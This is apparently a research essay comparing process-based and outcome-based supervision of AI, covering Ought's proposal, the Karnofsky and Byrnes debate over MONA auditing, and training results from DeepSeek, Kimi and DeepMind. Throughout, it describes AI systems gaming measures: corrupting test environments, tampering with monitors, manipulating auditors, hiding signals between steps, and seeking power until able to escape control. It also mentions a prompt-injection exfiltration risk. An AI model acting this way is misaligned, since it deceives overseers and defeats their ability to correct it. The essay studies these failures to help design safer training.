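Ought was thinking of forecasts over years and decades, and its premise holds up much better for these. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and a forecast of 80% has one of 0.22. Single results vary so much that detecting this difference with reasonable confidence takes more than 300 independent questions. A developer can collect that many short-term questions in a season, but 300 questions about the next 30 years can't be scored until the 2050s. Old 30-year questions aren't a good substitute, because a language model's training data already covers the intervening decades.

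Even past long-range forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy found that they were often too vague to judge, rarely gave confidence as a number, and in most cases had no simple baseline for comparison. A model trained on short-range questions could plausibly apply useful methods to long-range ones, such as checking how often similar events have happened before, but nobody can yet measure whether this works for 30-year forecasts.

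A minister wants to know what will happen if a law passes and what will happen if it doesn't. Only one of these futures will occur, so waiting can't show whether both forecasts were right. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test. They were also using a strategy game to study cause and effect, because a player can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

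Forecasts of AI progress, which Ought particularly wanted for AI policy, have been poor even months ahead. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it then solved one. Mathematics is an exception to Ought's premise about theoretical research, because a computer can check a formal proof at once. De Neufville cites AI's success with open mathematical problems as a reason for dropping his earlier doubts about AI forecasting, though he works with an AI forecasting company. No check like the one for formal proofs exists for a theory of how to align AI or for most ideas in the social sciences.

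### Rating the finished memo

Developers can train a model to write policy memos without waiting to see whether the policies succeed. They can ask experts to rate finished memos, then train the model on the ratings. This is still outcome-based in Ought's sense. A commenter on Ought's post went further and suggested that scarce human supervision might be better used to specify outcomes well than to improve complicated processes.

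Ought's answer was that such ratings don't fully separate "things seem good" from "things are good". A model that learns from them will pick up whatever impresses readers, which may include a confident tone and silence about awkward evidence. (Very capable systems might find worse ways to raise their ratings.)

But the answer also applies to Ought's own proposal. Its process-based business adviser imitates decisions that "look good to a human supervisor in foresight", so it too learns from what seems good. Supervising steps is better only if people judge steps more accurately than whole memos. They may well do so when the step is to check whether a source supports a sentence, since someone rating a 20-page memo will rarely check every source. They may do worse when something has been left out, because each step can look sound by itself, as the judges of the film reviews found.

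In 2019 Ought favoured a mixture of the two approaches. It accepted systems trained end to end as long as people could evaluate their outputs, and it wanted to split up the evaluation rather than the work. By 2022 it wanted the system itself to consist of understandable steps. Its experiments with human participants give little support for that change, since producing answers in pieces had gone so badly that the lab turned to evaluation instead. The experiments also did not test whether evaluation in pieces is better than a careful reading of the whole, because in the film-review experiment the people who had read the whole review supplied the answers that were treated as correct. A fair comparison would give two groups of judges equal time, one to rate whole memos and the other to rate steps, on questions whose answers only the researchers know.

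## The argument from gamed measures

A model that learns from expert ratings may pick up a confident tone, which does little harm as long as the model only writes memos. Ought's second reason for supervising steps concerns much more capable systems. Ought claimed that a system trained on results will eventually find harmful ways to make the results look good. It argued that a system built from parts that people understand would avoid this, and called this property "safety by construction".

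### How a stronger search finds the flaws in a measure

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) traces the danger to goals that nobody can specify. A developer may want an AI to avoid side effects that people would dislike if they understood them. No instrument measures such side effects, so the developer trains the AI on something measurable, such as sales or user ratings. The measure works tolerably well as long as the AI can only do ordinary things.

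A measure works less well as the AI gets better at searching. Suppose a company can choose among 1,000 pricing plans. One would trigger an accounting error that makes revenue appear to rise by 40%, and the others would change recorded revenue by at most 10%. A system that tries ten plans at random has a 1% chance of hitting the error. A system that tries all 1,000 is certain to hit it, and will choose that plan because it has the highest recorded revenue. The more capable system therefore serves the company worse, even though both have the same goal and measure.

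A capable system may also create errors of its own. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, gives the example of an AI whose code corrupts its test environment, so that the code appears to perform better than it does. If this raises the AI's reward, training will encourage it to look for more tricks that its supervisors won't notice. Ought expected very capable systems to even compromise sensors and corrupt institutions. An AI trained on pollution readings could tamper with the monitors, and one trained on a regulator's approval could find ways to control the regulator. In the worst case, AI systems would take over from people altogether.

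Ought held that AI systems will eventually game the measures used to score them if that is an easier way to a high score than doing the job. Developers can make cheating harder with better measures and better security, so the argument shows that the pressure to cheat grows with capability, but not that cheating is certain or when it will happen. Ought acknowledged that AI systems in 2022 were not yet good at gaming measures.

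### Parts that each have a justified role

The remedy was to do without the final score. Developers would build each part on the strength of an argument that it will do its job well, or have it built by another system whose behaviour they already understand. People already trust some conclusions because of the reasons for each step. Archaeologists, for example, can't check their dates for the first stone tools against a known answer. They date the layer of sediment around a tool using iron-bearing minerals in the sediment, which preserve a record of the earth's magnetic polarity when the layer formed.

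In such a system, sales don't affect the training of the part that assesses the risk of bias in medical studies, so training doesn't push it to favour studies that help to sell supplements. But each part still learns from some signal, and that signal can be wrong too. "Safety by construction" is therefore too strong a heading for the argument, which concludes only that "we may be able to avoid this failure mode."

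Ought expected this argument to merge eventually with the argument about tasks whose results nobody can measure. If people know only how to train AI on outcomes, they will either be unable to use it for most of what they care about or have very effective systems pursuing flawed objectives.

A secondary claim concerned inner alignment failure, in which a model might acquire the wrong aims even if its developers chose a good objective. Ought thought this most likely in models that can hide extensive knowledge, comparable to new branches of science that people can't follow. A model can hide less knowledge if developers limit its "black-box" computation, which nobody can inspect, and the unreadable information it carries from one step to the next.

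This is sensible, but thousands of short calls use a lot of computation, and the notes passed between them may carry a hidden signal, as in the loan experiment. Ought claimed only that the approach helps "on the margin", alongside research on reading the inner workings of neural networks and on finding out what models know. As developers get better at splitting up tasks, they need to rely less on that research.

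### Whether many parts are easier to predict than one goal

Ivan Vendrov, who commented on the original post, doubted that people would understand a process-based system better once it became complex. If he knew the outcome and environment a system was trained for, he thought he could probably predict its behaviour and failures much better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Hostile inputs can break either system, but developers can probably generate such inputs automatically for the trained one and guard against them.

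Software engineers know that parts can each work correctly and still interact badly. The number of possible interactions grows quickly, from 45 pairs among ten parts to 4,950 among 100. Checking every part of a large system therefore covers only a small fraction of what could go wrong in it.

Another reader, answering a related comment by Vendrov, gave the best reply. The reader argued that if developers train a system only on an outcome and don't know how it produces that outcome, it may not behave as they want in conditions unlike its training. Vendrov's kind of prediction is also least helpful in the cases that worried Ought. A manager who knows that an AI pursues recorded revenue can predict that recorded revenue will rise, but not whether the rise will come from better products or false accounts.

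The objection does show that understanding each part of a system is not enough to understand the whole. For a spam filter, which has a clear goal and makes mistakes that are easy to observe, training on outcomes and testing thoroughly may well be safer. The case for process-based training is stronger where the measure of success is poor and gaming it could do serious damage.

### Karnofsky's version: reward the plan, ignore the result

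Karnofsky took up the idea in an August 2022 essay about a fictional company called Magma. The company believes that within a year it can build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. It has between six months and two years to make that AI safer before a less careful rival catches up.

The essay describes process-based training as one way to build "limited" systems, which are less useful than Magma's best AI but also less dangerous. Magma asks such a system for a plan and rewards it if the plan makes sense to people, but rarely or never for how the plan works out. The AI can then get an undeserved reward only by manipulating the person reading the plan. It is much simpler to guard that review than everything that might happen in the world after someone carries the plan out.

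Karnofsky hoped that limited systems could improve Magma's cybersecurity, contribute to alignment research and help monitor stronger systems. He did not expect them to be enough alone, and combined them with attempts to read models' internal states, tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and AIs that check one another.

Karnofsky treated readable work as a related but separate aim. An AI asked for a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as today's could hand over obscure software and factory instructions, adding only that its instructions have always worked before. Or it could explain the engineering so well that a team could build the panel without it. Karnofsky thought Magma should prefer the explanation, but he attributed the safety benefit to the source of the reward. This differs considerably from relying on a system made of understandable parts. The two versions aren't independent,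 however, because Karnofsky also got the idea mainly from Paul Christiano.

### The procedure that Byrnes arrived at

Byrnes first pictured the proposal as an AI that works on making lidar, a laser sensor for cars, cheaper. The AI prints each step, starting with step 1, to list the technical approaches and the cost of their parts, and step 1.1, to search every paper and patent and group them by approach. This picture led him to object that the AI could be doing hidden thinking between printouts, because developers plan how to train it but only hope that the printed steps are all that is going on.

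Karnofsky works out a better reading in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*. He describes an AI that thinks for a limited time about what to do next, does it, and repeats. Most steps go ahead without an audit. At a few steps chosen at random, auditors have the AI suggest several alternatives, question it closely about its reasoning, and train it toward the alternative they like best, without finding out how any of them would turn out.

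Byrnes tested this with a case in which the AI, given free access to the internet, breaks into a website, reads a paywalled textbook on reducing manufacturing costs, and uses what it learned to propose a better first step for the lidar project. Auditors who see only the proposal will reward the AI for the break-in. Karnofsky replied that this would happen only if the AI could browse unsupervised while generating the alternatives for an audit, and that auditors could forbid browsing at that point.

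The procedure in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* is stricter:

1. The AI thinks in a closed environment. It can use a saved copy of the internet, but can't send anything out or talk to people.
2. It proposes a specific action outside that environment, such as sending an email with a given text to a given address.
3. For a small fraction of proposals, auditors stop everything and judge how reasonable the action looks before anyone carries it out.
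4. Training adjusts only what the AI did since its previous proposal, and uses no other source of reward.
5. When there is no audit, a simple program can carry out the proposal immediately.

Step 5 lets the AI run a project in the real world between audits without human help, so the procedure differs from locking it up for good. The consequences of the AI's actions never affect its reward, because training never extends beyond a period that the AI spent in the closed environment. Karnofsky had denied that confinement was the point, but Byrnes could not think of a case in which the benefit came from anything else. They eventually agreed on the description, apart from a simplification.

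### An AI told to raise revenue

A software company might tell an AI to raise its subscription revenue over the next year, and train it on outcomes. The AI changes prices, edits the website and writes to customers, and every month training reinforces whatever came before a rise in revenue. One month the AI happens to move the cancel button to a page few customers find. Fewer people cancel, so training makes such changes more frequent. Later the AI books some of next year's contracts as this year's income, which also raises the figure. Training has made the AI better at both tricks, though nobody at the company wanted either.

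Byrnes illustrated this pattern with an AI that is supposed to make money ethically but secretly steals a little. The AI does something bad by chance or clumsily, is rewarded for it, and does it more often. Byrnes was most concerned about actions that gain power, such as acquiring money, influence or computing resources. Training could reinforce these actions while they are too small to notice, until the AI is bold and skilled enough to escape control. He concluded that the procedure prevents this.

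With process-based training, the AI proposes moving the button and a manager judges the proposal before the website changes. If she sees that it will trap customers, she marks it down. If she doesn't, the change goes ahead and revenue rises, but this doesn't affect training. The AI still learns that she likes proposals of this kind, which is a problem, but it doesn't learn that trapping customers raises revenue. A good proposal, such as reminding customers whose bank cards have expired, earns the same reward whether it brings in $50 or $50,000.

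The last point is also a drawback, because the company discards information about which ideas work. It will be tempted to recover that information through the manager. If she studies the revenue figures each month and starts to approve whatever seems to have raised them, her approval becomes a delayed measure of revenue.

### Supervisors who miss something

Like the process-based business adviser, the revenue AI learns from what looks good to its supervisor. Byrnes expected the AI's explanations to grow more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditors couldn't check them.

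Karnofsky answered that a habit of overselling proposals is not the kind that leads to losing control of AI. Byrnes was inclined to agree, since manipulating an auditor into giving a high mark is much less bad than manipulating her into helping the AI escape. This responds well to the fear of takeover but poorly to the fear of ordinary harm. A hospital that adopts a persuasive but mistaken plan to cut its night staff will harm patients even if the AI was optimizing only for a good mark.

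A series of steps can also do harm even when each step looks fine. Suppose the revenue AI proposes free trials that turn into paid subscriptions. It then proposes sending fewer reminder emails, because customers have complained about getting too many, and handling cancellations by phone, so that staff can offer discounts. Finally, it proposes shortening the phone line's hours to save money. A manager could defend each decision, but together they mean the company keeps charging people who want to cancel and can't.

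The best reply is that the AI gains nothing from preparing a trap over several steps if training adjusts each proposal separately, as in the MONA experiment with programming tests. A harmful combination should then arise only by accident, or because the AI acquired the aim in some other way. The obvious defence against accidents is to have someone review the whole plan, but that person would have to understand how all the steps fit together, and splitting the task was meant to make that difficult work unnecessary.

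### Where the AI's ability comes from

Byrnes thought there was another danger the procedure could not prevent. An AI might never seek power even slightly during training, then do so as soon as it has a real opportunity. Whether this is likely depends on how the AI became capable.

Karnofsky hoped that powerful AI would learn mostly by imitating human writing. In one hypothetical version, more than 99.999% of the training is imitation and the rest is reinforcement learning. Byrnes largely accepted that such an AI would only make plans whose means and ends are both typical of people, which would rule out a coup against humanity. But he doubted that this training could produce transformative AI, and he expected developers to rely much more on reinforcement learning. He pictured a system that learns somewhat as a person does over a lifetime, with a model of the world for planning and a learned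 sense of which thoughts and actions are worthwhile.

Such an AI would do its best work by thinking privately for long periods before each proposal. Rewarding good proposals would also reward whatever thinking produces them: setting subgoals, inventing strategies, noticing gaps in its own knowledge and predicting how an auditor will react. An AI would need the same abilities to plan an escape.

The AI would probably also come to care about the future beyond its next audit. An auditor approves actions that she expects to work, so an AI that can tell what will work is better at predicting her approval. In ordinary situations, a preference for approval and a preference for certain results lead to the same proposals, and training strengthens both. The two preferences lead to different proposals in unfamiliar situations, for example when the AI finds a way to get the results without the auditor.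 A capable AI might succeed on its first attempt, before anyone could correct it.

Karnofsky replied that the safety benefit holds even for an AI trained entirely by reinforcement learning, provided that auditors judge every step without knowing what followed. Developers would still not be reinforcing bad behaviour, and he thought unrewarded aims were noticeably less likely to cause trouble than rewarded ones. Byrnes allowed that training on outcomes might be even worse in this respect, but neither of them had experiments to settle the point.

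Ought's proposal to limit the hidden thinking within each step would address this danger directly. Byrnes agreed that he would stop worrying about a sudden bid for power if each step involved very little hidden thinking, but he would then doubt that the AI could do much useful work. He could not say how much hidden thinking is too much. An hour of thinking with a large scratchpad is clearly more worrying than a single pass through GPT-4, which is more worrying than a single pass through GPT-2.

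A developer can therefore argue that an AI trained on judgements of its steps has less incentive to tamper with distant results, because tampering brings it no reward. But the AI still has an incentive to impress whoever judges the next step, and the procedure does not rule out its having other aims.

### What the safety costs

Byrnes held stronger views on usefulness than on safety. He thought the "alignment tax", the capability a developer gives up for safety, would be very large for powerful AI and perhaps infinite, meaning that such an AI could do nothing significant.

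His reason is that the AI's position is stranger than an indifferent employee's. Even a lazy employee expects to meet the boss next week and knows that an email may get a reply. The AI acts as though the world will end just before it presses "send" and only the boss's judgment of the unsent email will ever matter. All progress on the project has to come from the auditor's ability to recognize it.

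That ability soon reaches its limit. An AI designing an aircraft might propose asking a bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. The question may be excellent, but the auditor can't know this without understanding the design so far and a good deal of metallurgy. She has to not only confirm that the question is reasonable but also prefer it to 1,000 or even 1,000,000 similar proposals that would not advance the project, since the AI has no reason of its own to choose the useful one. In the extreme case, she would have to redo much of the project for every audit.

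Decisions to gather information are particularly hard to audit. The lidar AI might say it is unsure about a laser safety rule and propose buying the official standard for $225. An auditor can judge whether she would be unsure, but she can't tell whether the AI is. Training therefore favours purchases that seem likely to help an AI in its position, which may not be the ones it needs.

Auditors will also reject good ideas that they can't follow. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a celebrated 37th move for reasons that people could not see. Expert players said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing in AlphaGo's style. Longer audits with AI assistance would rescue some of these ideas, but not all, and would take more resources.

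These objections are strongest against an AI that has to learn its skills from the audits. A model that has already learned to write like a competent engineer from engineers' work will usually ask the bolt supplier a sensible question without an auditor having to pick it out of a million, so audits only have to correct bad habits. The model can also keep written notes, which give the auditor some of the context she lacks, though the notes may leave out its real reasons. Byrnes warned that his conclusions might not apply to language models, and said the tax on 2023 AI systems might be zero or even negative.

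He has since updated the post twice, without revising this judgement. In January 2025 he noted that the idea was now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and in September 2025 he added that name to the title. The name describes the trade-off well, because training optimizes only the next step, and any foresight about where the project is going has to come from whoever approves that step or from what the model knew before the audits began.

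## The argument from lock-in and how the competition went

Byrnes thought that supervising steps might not make the AI systems of 2023 any less capable. Ought still considered the matter urgent, because it expected developers to settle on one way of building AI and then find it hard to change. It called such an approach an attractor and thought outcome-based training was a strong one.

### How joint training changes the parts

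In Ought's account, developers start with a sensible division of the task, track one overall measure, and train the whole system to raise it. The measure improves, but the parts gradually become impossible to interpret in isolation.

Suppose a chain of shops uses one model to forecast demand and another to turn the forecast into an order, and the second model always orders 10% too little. If developers train both models together on profit, the forecasting model may learn to overstate demand by 11%. The orders are now right and profit rises. But the figure labelled "demand" is wrong, and a manager who uses it to plan staffing will hire too many people. The change is also hard to reverse. If an engineer repairs the ordering model alone, the shops will order 11% too much, profit will fall, and the repair will look like a mistake.

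Ought's claim that end-to-end training can almost always improve a single measure is close to a mathematical certainty. Joint training can leave the parts unchanged, so the best system it could find scores at least as well as the original. In practice, training may not find that system, and a gain on past data may not carry over to new data. The claim also applies to only one measure at a time, and although the shops made more profit, they no longer had a reliable forecast.

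### A rule against blurred roles

Ought thought that an advanced process-based system could also keep itself process-based. In the shops, one part of the system might propose overstating demand by 11% and justify this by the extra profit. Another part, which checks proposals before they take effect, would reject this one because the forecasting model would no longer have a role that makes sense apart from profit. It would accept a proposal to repair the ordering model.

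Ought admitted that this second pull is much weaker than the first. The rule protects only the system that contains it, so a rival chain without the rule could overstate demand and earn more. The rule also depends on a fairly sharp distinction between parts with a clear role and parts without one. It's hard to say which kind of part a forecast is if it leans high because empty shelves cost more than spare stock.

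The main objection came from Vendrov, who asked why the people running such a system would add the rule at all. He wrote that in any real deployment they would face strong pressure to train end to end for the result. He was right that the argument was incomplete, because Ought had explained how a system could follow a rule but not why its owners would want one.

Owners may sometimes have reasons to keep a system process-based. The reader who had warned about behaviour in unfamiliar conditions thought it would probably worry operators even if they ignored catastrophes. Ought hoped for norms and laws similar to those on algorithmic transparency. The manager who plans staffing needs an accurate demand figure. But each of these reasons has to outweigh a measurable gain every time somebody proposes a change.

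Vendrov thought process-based systems were more likely to win on cost. A developer could train one network to turn a robotic arm's camera images directly into movements, or connect a general vision network to a general action network, with a shared way of representing objects in between. If a network for one kind of robot costs $1 million to train, a company with 20 kinds will pay $20 million. Two general networks at $4 million each would serve all 20 for $8 million. Vendrov noted that this argument works only while training costs more than running the networks. The savings would also give owners a reason to keep the modules separate, although a module can be cheap and reusable without anyone understanding what happens inside it.

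### Ought's forecasts

In April 2022 Ought judged that process-based systems were ahead. Most software used little machine learning, and where it did, the learned parts usually had small, clear jobs such as ranking search results. The comparison was generous to process-based systems because it counted ordinary software among them, and it provided little evidence about which kind of training would produce the most capable AI.

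Ought's own evidence suggested that outcome-based systems would prevail over process-based ones. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had begun with structured systems and replaced them with end-to-end ones that performed much better. DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps, and Ought thought their researchers preferred training on outcomes even where it worked worse. Ought still said that either approach could prevail, because impressive results from feedback on steps could change researchers' habits.

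Ought expected that if early advanced AI caused trouble, people would see that supervising steps was better and switch to it for the most important uses, provided that process-based systems were good enough by then. The work was urgent because somebody had to develop the know-how in advance. This makes the lock-in milder than the word "attractor" suggests. Ought worried more that people would have no good alternative to outcome-based training than that they would be unable to leave it. It also thought the world would probably be in good shape even if only most systems were largely process-based when AI became transformative.

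By January 2023 Reppert and colleagues were more pessimistic, and predicted that outcome-based training would "crush" process supervision unless somebody built scalable infrastructure. They meant tools that help a developer quickly trace a wrong answer to the step that caused it, versions of those tools that language models could operate, and ways to make long chains of calls cheaper. They also expected better models to help by making each step more reliable, although the steps would also be less necessary with such models.

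### DeepSeek's reward for the right answer

In 2023 OpenAI found that feedback on steps worked better than feedback on results for training reward models in mathematics, and for a while it looked as if impressive performance might come from feedback on steps. The larger change came with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and learn to do so largely through reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025 and published far more about its training.

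*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and had it write 16 answers to each. An answer earned a reward if a simple program found that the final answer was right or that the code passed its tests. It earned a second reward, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning and the final answer in their proper places. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

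Training then compared each answer with the others to the same question. An answer with reward *r* has an "advantage" of (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's 16 rewards. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Every step in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a right answer contains a bad step whose effect a later error cancels, training reinforces that step too.

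R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, though nobody had explicitly taught it to. DeepSeek had deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. In 2022, a commenter on Ought's post had similarly worried that a fixed process might limit a model's creativity.

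But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of more readable reasoning and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. This is a small case of the conflict Ought had described, and DeepSeek gave up only a little performance. A reward for consistent language also doesn't catch a bad argument written entirely in English.

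### Why DeepSeek set step rewards aside

DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score the individual steps of an answer. An appendix on unsuccessful attempts gives three problems with them:

1. It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
3. Once a learned model supplies the reward, the model in training "inevitably" finds ways to game it, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates the whole procedure.

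DeepSeek still found such models good at choosing among finished answers and guiding a search. In large-scale reinforcement learning, however, their benefits were small compared with the extra computation. The company cautioned that its failures did not prove the method incapable of producing good reasoning models, and it gave no figures for the comparison. (Another attempt, to break answers into parts and search through them as AlphaGo searches through moves, ran into the enormous number of ways a text can continue.)

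The first problem matters less for a system like Elicit, whose designers define the steps before any model runs. The second is more serious for Ought, because its whole proposal depends on someone being able to judge a step. The third conflicts with Ought's safety argument, which was to supervise steps because systems would game measures of results. In DeepSeek's experience, the learned judge of steps was easy to game, while the check on the final answer was robust.

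That comparison depends on the subject. A mathematics problem with a known answer has an unusually good outcome measure, and for reasoning tasks DeepSeek rejected learned reward models of both results and reasoning steps for the same reasons. It had to use learned rewards for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to gaming. DeepSeek also wrote that its reliable checks did not extend well to open-ended and long-form writing, where it relied more on examples. Such writing is much closer to the tasks Ought cared about.

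"Inevitably" may also be too strong. *Stop Summation* (2025) attributes the gaming of step rewards mainly to adding them up. It proposes using the minimum instead of the sum, which is also closer to how a proof works. Suppose one solution has nine steps that score 0.9 and a fatal error that scores 0.1, while another has five steps that all score 0.9. The flawed solution wins on the sum, 8.2 to 4.5, but loses on the minimum, 0.1 to 0.9.

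### Agents trained on whole tasks

Developers soon applied the same kind of training to agents, systems that use tools over many steps. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes one of the first, a direct alternative to Elicit that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. It learned to plan a search, backtrack and change direction through end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. Some of these tasks had known answers. For open-ended ones, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), another model graded the response against a rubric, a list of what a good response should contain. This let developers train on results even where no single answer was correct, though a response can score well on a rubric by merely seeming good.

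Two leaders of the project explained the choice in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Josh Tobin had previously worked at a startup that built agents as graphs of operations. People fixed the order of the steps, and language models made the decisions at some of them. This approach quickly produced a prototype but broke down in real use because nobody could anticipate every situation. The models also made poor decisions because nobody had trained them to make those particular ones. Tobin's main lesson was that "you get what you optimize for", which also fits Ought's warning.

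Both leaders allowed exceptions. Isa Fulford thought a fixed graph made sense for a specific, predictable workflow, and Tobin preferred human-written code for firm rules, such as keeping a model away from a database. A systematic literature review might qualify as predictable, since reviewers are supposed to choose their method in advance, but an exploratory search does not. Elicit later moved toward agents.

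*Kimi-Researcher* (2025), from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, describes a research agent that takes an average of 23 reasoning steps per task. The agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through end-to-end reinforcement learning. Moonshot argued that hand-built workflows need frequent repairs as models change, and that human demonstrations of long tasks are hard to collect and go out of date when the tools change.

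Its reward formula shows how a system can reward every step without supervising the steps themselves. Step *i* of a successful run with *T* steps earns *r* × *γ*^(*T* − *i*), where *r* is the reward for the result and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *γ* is 0.95 and *r* is 1, the first step earns 0.63 in a run of 10 steps and 0.38 in a run of 20. The agent learns to finish sooner, but a useful search and a pointless one earn the same reward if they come at the same point in equally long successful runs.

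These results show that training on outcomes greatly improves an agent, but not that it beats the best system of supervised steps. Moonshot deliberately left workflows that use several leading models out of its comparison, and Fulford and Tobin, who had a product to promote, reported no controlled test.

Other companies made similar choices. In *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL*, Schmid found that all three developers trained mainly on outcomes they could verify and added model-based judgements for open-ended work. Outcome-based training also gained the kind of infrastructure that Reppert and colleagues had wanted for steps. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot ran reinforcement learning for the later Kimi K3 inside 51 million isolated virtual machines.

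### What remained of the steps

Task decomposition remained in use. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an "Agent Swarm" that splits a complex task into subproblems and has up to 100 subagents work on them in parallel. This resembles factored cognition only on the surface, because Moonshot used the outcome of the whole task to train the model that splits it.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement defines the reward as *λ* times a bonus for starting subagents plus (1 − *λ*) times a score for the finished task. During training *λ* falls from 0.1 to 0, so by the end only the finished task counts. Moonshot added the bonus because the coordinating model otherwise tended to do everything through a single agent. The work was split for speed, and nothing in this reward favours subtasks that a person could check. But the subagents stayed frozen during this training, so their general skills could not drift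 to suit the coordinator the way the demand forecast did to suit the ordering model.

It is unclear how common such training is. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies Kimi as the only industrial system in its sample whose developer explicitly disclosed using reinforcement learning to train the coordinator. OpenAI's coding product Codex also runs agents in parallel, but its public materials don't establish that OpenAI trained them as a team.

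Helper models with clearly named roles can also be trained on results far downstream of their own work. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) surveys subagents that search, build memories or plan for a main model that stays frozen. One search agent is rewarded only if the main model answers correctly from the documents the agent retrieved. The loan experiment used the same arrangement, with a frozen model's decision determining the reward for a summary. The search agent may learn to find good evidence, or just whatever text prompts the right answer.

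People can still read much of what these agents do. Deep research displays its steps and sources while it works, and since February 2026 users have been able to interrupt it with new instructions. But a second model writes the summary of its reasoning that users see, so a user who corrects an error there may be correcting the summary and not the reasoning. Some firm limits also remain outside the model. For example, OpenAI does not let deep research construct arbitrary web addresses, because a malicious page could trick it into putting private data in an address and sending it out.

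Vendrov's prediction about cost came partly true. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its agent on Kimi K2.5, and the search company Chroma started from an open OpenAI model. The module they reused was an entire general-purpose model, which each company then trained further on results. Reusing a model saved money but did not keep the steps inside the system understandable.

The January 2023 forecast was therefore right about the direction, at least for tasks with checkable results, and the change took only about two years. The change is weaker evidence for lock-in, because developers chose outcome-based training to raise performance and would have done so even if the choice were easy to reverse. It would be evidence for an attractor if a developer wanted to return to supervised steps, perhaps after a serious failure, and could not.

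## What later researchers made of the idea

Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI adopted Ought's way of training AI systems but mostly not its way of building them. They had a single model write out its reasoning and gave feedback on the steps. Much of the later evidence for and against "process supervision" therefore concerns systems that Ought would not have called process-based.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

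Seven months after Ought's post, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) published the first direct comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. They cited Stuhlmüller and Byun for the distinction between the two kinds of feedback, and believed theirs was the first empirical paper to discuss it.

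The researchers trained the process-based model to imitate complete solutions written by people. They gave the outcome-based model only five worked examples, had it generate 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained it on every solution with the right final answer, regardless of the reasoning. They repeated the generation and training several times.

In the test, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. Either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. People then checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers per model.

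| Model learned from | Chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

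The two kinds of training produced nearly the same number of right answers, and outcome-based training needed only the numerical answer to each problem instead of a full solution. But the outcome-based model's right answers contained faulty steps much more often. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", but still correctly concluded that he uses 12 in two days. A student would be worse off trying to learn from this solution than seeing only the answer.

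The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. Under majority voting, the error rate is 7.9% for the outcome-based model and 4.8% for the process-based one if only errors marked by both raters count. If errors marked by either rater count, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%.

The most surprising result was that the reward model trained on final answers also learned something about reasoning. After each step, it predicted whether the solution would end in the right answer. These predictions agreed with people's labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels used in training only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

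They warned that this might not happen outside mathematics. A wrong step in a calculation usually makes the final answer wrong, but a system can raise users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. They recommended feedback on outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and feedback on process elsewhere. But they recognized that giving feedback on process can be hard work for people. For example, a developer can train a system to design chip layouts by measuring power consumption and area, while supervising the design process would take detailed expert knowledge.

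The people who labelled steps in the experiment could see a correct solution and marked the first major mistake. The experiment therefore did not test whether people can label steps without knowing the answer, as they would have to in policy or long-range forecasting.

### 800,000 labelled steps

OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues described the work in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style math problems, marking each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. A reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of about 90%, but if one of them falls to 20%, the score falls to about 18%.

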